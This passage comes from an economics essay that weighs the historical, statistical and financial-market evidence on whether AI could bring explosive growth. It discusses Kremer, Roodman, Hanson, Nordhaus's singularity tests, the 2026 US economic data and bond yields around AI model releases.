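where p is population, g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is land's share of income. Twice as many people means twice the growth rate, so population would become infinite at a finite date. In Kremer's estimates, which go back to one million BC, the growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people.

Other evidence supports the Malthusian half of the model. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land made populations denser but had no significant effect on living standards.

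For the other half, Kremer found something close to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, their technology levels ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so probably their initial populations. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and everyone on Flinders Island had died. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways besides size. The simplest version of the model also predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas.

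### Roodman's curve and Hanson's jumps

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked at output instead of population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a curve to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people at $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Roodman added random shocks to the model, hoping to make infinite output possible but not inevitable. In the model, it was still all but certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The median is also 2047 in the published technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026).

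The curve has some basis in theory, because standard growth models produce it when output goes into better technology as well as more capital and people. If one generation doubles its workers, capital, skills and technology, output quadruples. If the next generation reinvests at the same rate, it can triple all four, and output rises ninefold.

The 16-year range allows for shocks and imprecision in the fit, but it assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman's own tests suggest that it is wrong. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Growth was again unexpectedly high up to 1870 and 1913, and it has been unexpectedly low since 1990. On the fitted line, the growth rate is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which gives over 6 percent for 2019 and about 8.5 percent for 2026. World output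 actually grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

Roodman does not expect infinite output and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output soars and then collapses.

Robin Hanson sees jumps where Roodman sees a curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years into three modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In the terms used here, Roodman's history shows accelerating growth, and Hanson's shows growth that has accelerated twice. These are the figures from Hanson's preferred model, as revised in May 2000:

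| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | probably within a century |

The last row assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Even a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would multiply output almost seven million times in a year, far faster than 30 percent growth. The possible starting dates run from 1976 to 2120, depending on what Hanson assumes the modes have in common, and two of them had passed before the paper appeared. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, though with a doubling time of days.

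Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the model has not forecast well. Fitted to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output rose 37-fold. It has since overestimated growth, putting the world rate at 5 to 6 percent a year in 2020, well above the average of the previous two decades.

### Why the acceleration stopped

If growth still rose with population along Kremer's straight line, a population of eight billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half. Von Foerster projected that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, though he presumably chose the exact day as a joke.

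Population growth slowed because richer families had fewer children. When people were very poor, higher incomes made populations grow faster. As incomes rose further, parents' time became more valuable and education more worthwhile, so they chose smaller families. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, which includes this change, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise and the birth rate then falls.

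Davidson dates the change to about 1880. After that, extra output no longer led to more people, and so to more researchers. The number of researchers kept growing for other reasons, but only fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. The same theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

A condition from Erdil and Besiroglu shows why AI workers might matter for growth. Growth accelerates if β + r is greater than 1, where β is the share of income earned by inputs that people can increase by reinvesting output, and r is the returns to research. They take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

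| Period | Inputs that grow with output | β | β + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | People and capital | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.99 to 1.22 |
| Since then | Capital | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| With AI workers who can do every job | Capital and AI workers | 0.95 | 1.27 |

The range in the top row comes from the two values Kremer considers for land's share, a third and a tenth. The bottom row uses the 5 percent land share from Trammell and Korinek's model. Applying a modern value of r to ancient farmers is questionable, but the comparison illustrates the defenders' argument. Capital and technology alone fall well short of the threshold, and adding AI workers would put the economy back above it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the same argument. The new loop could also run faster than the old one, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker.

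The argument depends on the claim that population size drove past growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to the rival view that institutions mattered more. If that view is right, a larger workforce of machines would raise growth less than the table implies.

### A smooth acceleration or one jump

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates most of this work relies on, acknowledged that they had "pulled numbers out of the sky," though not often. Output figures for most of the time before 1800 are largely population figures multiplied by a subsistence income, so they add little independent evidence.

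Kremer's partial answer is that random errors should hide the pattern, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. Three other sets of estimates also show faster growth in larger populations. Errors that are all in the same direction would be more serious, but they need not exaggerate the acceleration. Oliver Kim argues in Asterisk that long-run GDP estimates miss how much new technology transforms life, so modern growth may be greater than the figures show.

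The more damaging objection is that the good fit may come mostly from the last few centuries. Kremer's own population estimates give these growth rates:

| Period | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
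| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% |

Growth sped up after 5000 BC and again after 1500. Between those dates, it was faster in the last thousand years BC than in the next fifteen centuries, even though there were far more people to have ideas in the later period. Growth averaged 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BC and the year 1, about the same as the 0.073 percent Kremer reports for the year 1 to 1600. Kremer finds that average growth doubled from 0.037 percent before the year 1, but only because the earlier period includes five millennia of very slow growth before 5000 BC.

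In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel used only data up to 1700 to estimate the exponent that describes how strongly growth depended on population size. Kremer's simple model needs an exponent of 1, and plain exponential growth would give 0. Garfinkel's range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Roodman replied that any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinite output, and most of Garfinkel's range is above zero. The early data therefore count against Kremer's simplest version, but they cannot distinguish a slow acceleration from none. Roodman also conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate.

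If the Industrial Revolution was a single jump, Roodman's date of 2047 loses its basis, but growth could still accelerate again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if a new growth mode emerged about 200 years ago, a still faster one might follow. On this reading, history provides a precedent for another acceleration but no way to predict its date.

### What 150 steady years can show

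The record of steady growth has much better data, and it covers more growth than its length in years suggests. The years from 1820 to 2019 make up less than 2 percent of the time since 10,000 BC, but on Roodman's figures they contain more than six of the fifteen or so doublings of world output. If growth accelerates because the economy gets bigger, and not just because time passes, the modern period should count as evidence for far more than its share of the years.

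The record also covers only one country. Davidson notes that growth has been less regular in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

The growth record covers inventions such as electricity, cars and computers, which made workers more productive without adding to their number. None of them could replace a person in every job. Their history is good evidence against large claims about growth from AI that remains a tool, but it provides little evidence about machines that could replace workers and researchers entirely, because no such machines have existed.

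The assumption that growth will stay at 2 percent also needs justification. Over the past 80 years, growth stayed constant only while the number of researchers grew exponentially. As population growth slows, the same theory predicts that growth in income per person will slow too, unless something else increases research effort. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for near-term forecasts and more on the long record for distant ones.

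### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 20, 2026) suggests why debates like this one change so few minds. The author is evidently Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate. Clancy thinks the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience mostly unrelated to AI. Clancy's example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth goes to infinity under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others.

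After the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave very fast growth a 2.5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent. Suppose new evidence appears that is twice as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't. That should raise their estimates to about 5 and 40 percent. To raise the superforecaster's estimate to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if such growth is coming.

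Clancy admits that the explanation is partly circular if a strong argument means one that changes minds. People can also ignore good arguments. But the explanation seems right for the historical evidence. The early population data fit constant growth about as well as slow acceleration. And both camps would expect 150 years of steady growth from an economy without AI workers, so the record cannot do much to decide between them.

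Starting beliefs also depend on which history people have seen. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert was 90 percent sure that GDP per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier.

### How much each past should count

The history of growth should count as almost no evidence that output will become infinite at a finite date. The support comes from extrapolated curves. The date von Foerster predicted has passed, and world growth is already far below the rate that Roodman's curve implies.

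The long series gives slightly more support to the claim that the growth rate will rise without limit but stay finite. In that series, the growth rate rose a hundredfold over about seven thousand years, but the rise ended when extra output stopped producing extra people. The series is therefore a better precedent for another acceleration than for one that never stops.

The long-run growth data matter most for the claim that growth could reach 20 to 30 percent a year. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice before, which is a good reason not to put the chance of a third such rise near zero. But this precedent is relevant only if machines can replace people in both production and research. Otherwise, the record of steady growth is the better guide, and it shows no sign of an explosion.

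A lasting rise in growth to 4 or 5 percent a year also has a precedent. Kremer puts growth in income per person at 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent by the end, a larger proportional rise than AI would need to cause. But no invention since then has raised the American growth rate for long. That steady American record deserves the most weight here, because a rise of this size might come from AI that, like those earlier inventions, helps workers without replacing them.

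Two periods in the history of growth are consistent with a one-time gain. Before 1800, a better plough or crop raised incomes only until the population caught up. In the United States, the faster growth of 1950 to 1973 also faded.

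## What economic data show so far

The long-run record doesn't settle whether growth is about to speed up, but there might be early signs in current data. If machines were starting to drive growth, productivity should be rising faster, and owners of capital should be receiving a larger share of national income. Nordhaus devised a set of tests for these signs in American data and hoped they would be used to track the results over time.

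### Nordhaus's six tests

Summaries differ on how many tests the paper has. The 2017 revision, which supplies the figures below, gives the number as five but describes six, and its table of results also has six. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six for the published article of 2021. All six concern production. The paper also has a test of consumer demand, which probably explains why one commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, counts seven. Another commenter lists six, but replaces two of them with tests of wages and the price of capital. Those two probably come from the 2015 version, because the 2017 appendix still contains data on both.

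For these tests, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, so they are tests for explosive growth.

| Test | What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of capital for labour | An elasticity above 1 | An elasticity too close to 1 to tell which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
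| Capital share of income | A rise towards 100% | A rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but not until about 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | An ever faster rise | A fall of 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | A rise from 9.1% in 1990 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity growth missed by the accounts | Fast growth in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

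Information capital here means computers and similar equipment, plus software, research and other intellectual property. Four tests were negative or ambiguous and two were only weakly positive, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the 2021 article reaches the same conclusion.

The demand test is whether people spend a larger share of their money on the goods that get cheaper fastest. Since 1929, Americans have tended to spend a slightly smaller share on those goods, across up to 90 categories of consumption. This is a mild case of Baumol's cost disease, and it slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

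### Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour

The substitution test matters most, but the data on it are the least clear. Nordhaus cites two estimates from 2014. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing, while Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25. A 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko found that the weight of the evidence favored a value below one.

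His own estimates for American business depend on whether technology has steadily favoured one input over the other:

| Period | If technology favoured neither input | If it steadily favoured one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |

An invented example shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose capital per worker doubles, and the ratio of capital income to labour income rises by 19 percent. If nothing else has changed, the extra capital raised the ratio, and the elasticity is 1.33. But if new kinds of machine would have raised the ratio by 41 percent anyway, the extra capital must have lowered it, and the elasticity is 0.8. The 19 percent rise alone is not enough to distinguish between these cases.

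Nordhaus also made a rougher calculation for information capital. For information processing equipment, the elasticity was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.7 after 2000, when prices kept falling and the equipment's share of the capital stock fell too. For software it was still 1.25. Nordhaus was comparing information capital with other capital, so these figures do not measure how easily computers replace people.

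Even a precise estimate for the past might not apply to AI that can do a whole job, because nearly all the data come from changes that reduced the number of workers needed without eliminating them. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft pilots. Cutting the number in an aircraft from two to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to zero makes output per pilot infinite.

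### Projections a century long

The two positive tests put the singularity far in the future only because Nordhaus extends past trends at their old pace. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. With the share near 40 percent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. But under the singularity hypothesis such trends will speed up, so a projection that assumes they won't is weak evidence against it. A participant in the forum discussion also objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data.

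The productivity test is better evidence because it does not need a projection. In the growth model behind the tests, improvements in machines add to growth in proportion to capital's share of income. If all machines were improving by 10 percent a year, as in the simulation, and capital earned 40 percent of income, the improvements alone would add 4 percentage points to annual growth. The whole U.S. economy was growing more slowly than that in 2014, so it was not on the simulated path, regardless of how the capital share was changing.

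That is a verdict on the economy before modern AI. Nordhaus's productivity data end in 2014, eight years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a Transformation Tracker that updates three of the six tests and adds other indicators, for a total of twelve. The lab uses it to look for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

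For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010, and compares the average of the latest year with the results. A value higher than at least 95 percent of the simulations is strong evidence of a transformation. One between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and one in the bottom fifth is evidence against. On July 1, 2026 the results were:

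| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity (TFP), output per hour and energy use; two measures of how far machines produce goods without labour |

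The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier version of its tracker differed only in that the lab rated interest rates as neutral.

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce strong evidence in about 0.6 of the twelve indicators and mild evidence in 1.8, on average. In fact, two show strong evidence and four show mild evidence, well above what chance would produce. But three of these six concern software, research or computing equipment, so the six are not all independent signs. Both strong results also come from trends that began long before modern AI. Because the simulations hold each trend flat from 2010, a series that keeps rising as before will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab chose this design so that a persistent trend would count as evidence, but it means that a "strong" result need not indicate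 a recent change in trend.

The two measures of production without labour come closest to testing whether machines can build machines. They calculate the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital, both at the final producer and at all its suppliers. For example, if a chip factory keeps half the price of a chip and pays 80 percent of that half to capital, and its suppliers pay 40 percent of the other half to capital, the total share is 60 percent. At 100 percent, the product would need no human labour anywhere in the supply chain. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. On this evidence, the economy has not begun to move towards machines building machines without human labour, the process that would produce explosive growth.

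The lab dropped the substitution test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped the test for productivity that the standard accounts miss, because those accounts by definition lack the data, but it plans to add its own measure.

Its objection to the test of capital relative to output is more fundamental, because the ratio could move either way. Machines might multiply before they raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce far more than capital does now, which would push it down. In the economy described earlier, where machines did all the work and output grew by 20 percent a year, capital was worth less than ten months' output, compared with about three years' output in the United States today. Nordhaus counts a better machine as more capital, which makes a rise in the ratio more likely. But even in his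 model the ratio eventually stops rising, because output becomes proportional to capital.

### The American economy in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026). That would fit a lasting rise in growth to 4 or 5 percent if it continued for years. One quarter is weak evidence, because an annual rate of 4.3 percent means that output rose by only about 1.1 percent in three months, and quarterly figures vary widely. Growth was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of that year, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Revisions are also large. The first official estimate for the latest quarter was 3.4 percent, according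 to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Much of the growth came from building AI rather than from using it. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, by the first estimate, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information processing equipment, 9.6 percent in software and 7.5 percent in research. Imports offset part of this because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods had surged. Home building also shrank as data centres displaced it.

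The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so its share of growth can only be estimated roughly. If computing equipment and software each make up about 2.5 percent of GDP, then at the reported rates they would together add about 1.2 percentage points to growth, or 0.7 points if half the equipment came from abroad. On those assumptions, spending on computing accounted for between a fifth and a third of the 3.4 percent. This estimate includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out data-centre buildings.

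Growth from AI investment lasts only while the spending keeps rising. If AI investment rises from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing the next year beyond what the new machines produce. Heather Long, the chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, wrote on X that a slowdown in AI investment is likely and that growth probably won't stay this high in 2027, according to the Kansas Press Association. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a December survey in which macroeconomists expected growth to continue but saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. However, the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, an increase equal to roughly 1.5 percent of American GDP.

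An investment boom would occur early in a machine-driven economy, but it would also occur if investors wrongly expected one. By the tracker's measure, information processing equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it last had in the early 2000s, after the internet boom.

Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is producing economic gains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years and below the 2.5 percent average that Jones found for 1948 to 2013. The figure rules out a large effect so far, but not a small one. Estimating the effect requires knowing how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe. If it would have grown by 2 percent, the figure fits Acemoglu's estimate of less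 than 0.1 percentage points a year. If it would have grown by 1.4 percent, the figure fits Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

The fall in the labour share looks more dramatic. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. This measure covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it is lower than the 55 percent that Karger and colleagues give for US business. If the labour share fell as fast as Nordhaus found the capital share rising after 2000, it would take another 63 years to reach 20 percent.

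### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Workers' share of income can fall for reasons other than automation. Nordhaus counts everything except employees' compensation as capital income, including the wear of buildings and equipment, royalties on minerals and some earnings that are actually pay for work. Some economists attribute much of the increase in capital's share to housing or to measurement errors. Weaker competition can also raise that share by letting companies charge more and keep the difference as profit.

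The AI boom could itself raise capital's share, even if the chips have not yet replaced any workers, because chipmakers earn very large profits when many companies compete for scarce chips. Those profits could disappear once supply catches up.

The capital share was already rising steadily by 2000, which also counts against AI as the main cause. A sharp break from that trend would be much stronger evidence, particularly if output per hour also began growing faster. A singularity requires both changes, and so far only the capital share has moved in the expected direction.

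### How much warning the data would give

We should expect little change in the data if nothing is happening, but also if an acceleration is still a few years away. Suppose that AI systems that do people's jobs earn 0.5 percent of national income, and that this fraction doubles every year. After three years it would be 4 percent. If all of the increase came from workers, the labour share would have fallen by 3.5 points, less than the 4.5-point drop that Jones had found by 2012. After another three years, the fraction earned by AI would be 32 percent, and the change would be obvious in the data.

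Delays in official statistics would take away some of the warning time. The tracker averages each indicator over a year, and the GDP estimate that raised July-to-September growth by 0.9 percentage points from the first estimate didn't come out until late November. In the example, a year's delay at the wrong moment is the difference between 8 and 16 percent of national income.

The lack of unusual change in the data so far is therefore good evidence that explosive growth has not begun and fairly good evidence that it will not begin in the next year or so, but weak evidence about the mid-2030s. Narrower measures, such as the capital share along the electronics supply chain, may provide the most useful early signs, because machines could begin to build machines in one industry long before they dominated the whole economy.

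### Gains that GDP misses

GDP records what people pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain. Someone who replaces a $200-a-year accountant with a free chatbot may get equally good advice, but the accounting services counted in GDP fall by $200. If the person spends that money on something else, total GDP stays the same and doesn't reflect the benefit of the chatbot.

Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was about as good as a separate camera that sold for $100 to $200. Nordhaus reports that, as of 2016, American statisticians made no explicit adjustment for the quality of mobile phones. He roughly estimates that people gained $25 billion a year from being able to take many more photographs.

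If statisticians underrate a technology that companies use, the gain should still appear in those companies' measured productivity. An airline that uses software to fill more seats, for example, carries more passengers with the same crews and aircraft. Businesses bought 77 percent of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, so Nordhaus looked for unusual productivity growth outside the computer industry. He found no general acceleration between 1987 and 2014. Total factor productivity in computers and electronics grew unusually fast, at almost 8 percent a year, but even there growth slowed after 2000.

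This check works best in industries whose output is easy to count, such as steel or corn, and Nordhaus acknowledges that it works less well in finance and health care. That is a bigger problem for AI than it was for earlier computers, because AI is most useful in office work. If lawyers use AI to write better contracts at the same price, the accounts may show no change.

Nordhaus supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in the information technology consumers buy by 10 percentage points a year, an error he regards as surely too large. These purchases make up about 2.5 percent of GDP. The 2017 revision of his paper puts the resulting error in overall productivity growth at 0.025 points a year, but 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 points. The corrected figure is a quarter of the TFP growth measured for 2000 to 2014, so official statistics could be missing more productivity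 growth than the paper implies.

An error of that size matters for the small estimates. It is four times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI, so the official figures might never show whether he was right. But it is too small to hide explosive growth. For GDP to miss even one extra percentage point of growth, the benefits it leaves out would have to increase by roughly $300 billion every year, or about $900 per American. For measured growth to be 2 percent when true growth was 20 percent, the yearly increase would have to be eighteen times as large.

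## What interest rates and share prices show

Economic statistics measure past growth, but investors who lend money for ten or thirty years have to forecast the decades ahead. If they expected AI to make nearly everyone much richer within that time, long-term interest rates should already be high.

The relevant interest rate is the real rate, which is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. The US government sells bonds called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the last payment. When investors want fewer bonds, prices fall and yields rise.

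### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, few want to lend and many want to borrow, which pushes up the real interest rate. The simplest formula for it is

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ measures impatience, g is the growth people expect in their consumption, and η measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people grow richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

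With δ at 1 percent and η at 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. In the second case, lenders will be 30 percent richer in a year, so they value each dollar they get back less than the dollar they lent, and they need about $1.31 back for each dollar they lend. Economists usually put η between 0.5 and 5, so the rate with 30 percent growth could be between 16 and 151 percent, and even 16 percent is far above today's rates.

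Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to infer what investors expect from AI. They note that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. In the formula, a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to δ. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors hold neither the most hopeful nor the most frightening expectations.

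Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, and ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts from a larger group. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in rate changes. The data also cover only ordinary growth rates, and nobody can check whether the link would hold at 30 percent growth.

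### What today's yields count against

The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and 2.95 percent a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). These yields are high by recent standards. The 30-year TIPS yield was 3.05 percent in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010, though it had reached 4.40 percent between 1998 and 2001 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026).

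Yields would be much higher if investors confidently expected explosive growth, but not if they saw only a small chance of it. The next table applies the formula, with δ at 1 percent and η at 1, to investors who think growth will either stay at 2 percent or jump to 30 percent.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year rate if it would happen now | Thirty-year rate if it would happen in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
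| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 31.3% | 11.7% |

A small chance of a jump in growth has little effect on interest rates, because people who have become very rich would hardly care about a bond's payment. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the cases where growth stays normal. A 10 percent chance of an immediate jump lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 9 percent, which raises its annual yield by only about one percentage point.

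Today's yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth to begin within about ten years. They are weaker evidence about the following decade, and they can't rule out a 10 percent chance that it begins in the 2040s. Halperin went a little further in a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). With the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, he thought investors did not expect such growth in the next ten years, or "maybe even the next 20".

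The strong statement is harder to test, because output could become infinite after any bond has matured. In the earlier example where output becomes infinite after 100 years, growth averages only 2.4 percent over the first 30 years. If investors were certain of that path, the 30-year rate would be 3.4 percent instead of 3.0 percent.

Yields also cannot settle whether growth will rise to 4 or 5 percent a year. In the formula, a rate of 2.9 percent corresponds to growth of 1.9 percent. But Chow and colleagues also fitted a line to past real rates and the GDP growth that followed them. For the American rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, the line gives a forecast of 2.6 percent growth a year over ten years. For a rate of 2.9 percent, it would give about 4 percent. They warn against taking the line seriously, and Halperin said in the interview that growth of 5 percent would be hard to infer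 from interest rates.

Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, notes that output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year for about eight years during the 1990s boom, up from 1.7 percent, and argues that real rates today are lower than a similar boom would justify. A small one-time gain would be hard to detect in interest rates, because if investors expected AI to raise output by a total of 1 percent over ten years, the formula's ten-year rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

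### Bond yields around AI releases

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that rising real rates accounted for most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026. Better prospects for AI are one possible reason real rates rose. If investors think AI matters for growth, yields should move around the release of each major new model, because it gives them information about how fast the technology is improving.

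Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance produced movements as large.

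Long-term bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Much of the drop came before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Over a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, chance would produce such a large movement only about 4 percent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over the full window that probability is 13 percent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

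Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

The formula predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth. In a simple model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they do not conclude that investors expect AI to slow growth.

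They infer that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, since even a one-time gain from it could move yields by a tenth of a percentage point.

The result may also depend on the kind of model. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an earlier version of the study. Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample included only four companies, all with closed flagship models, but they got similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open.

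*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around AI releases, the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Stanford's tracker treats higher real rates as a sign of transformation. These results weaken the case for doing so, although investors may also change their minds about AI on other days.

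AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting faster growth, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. Horwich (2026) reports in a Minneapolis Fed article, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, that this investment was pushing rates up but weaker investment in housing was offsetting the effect.

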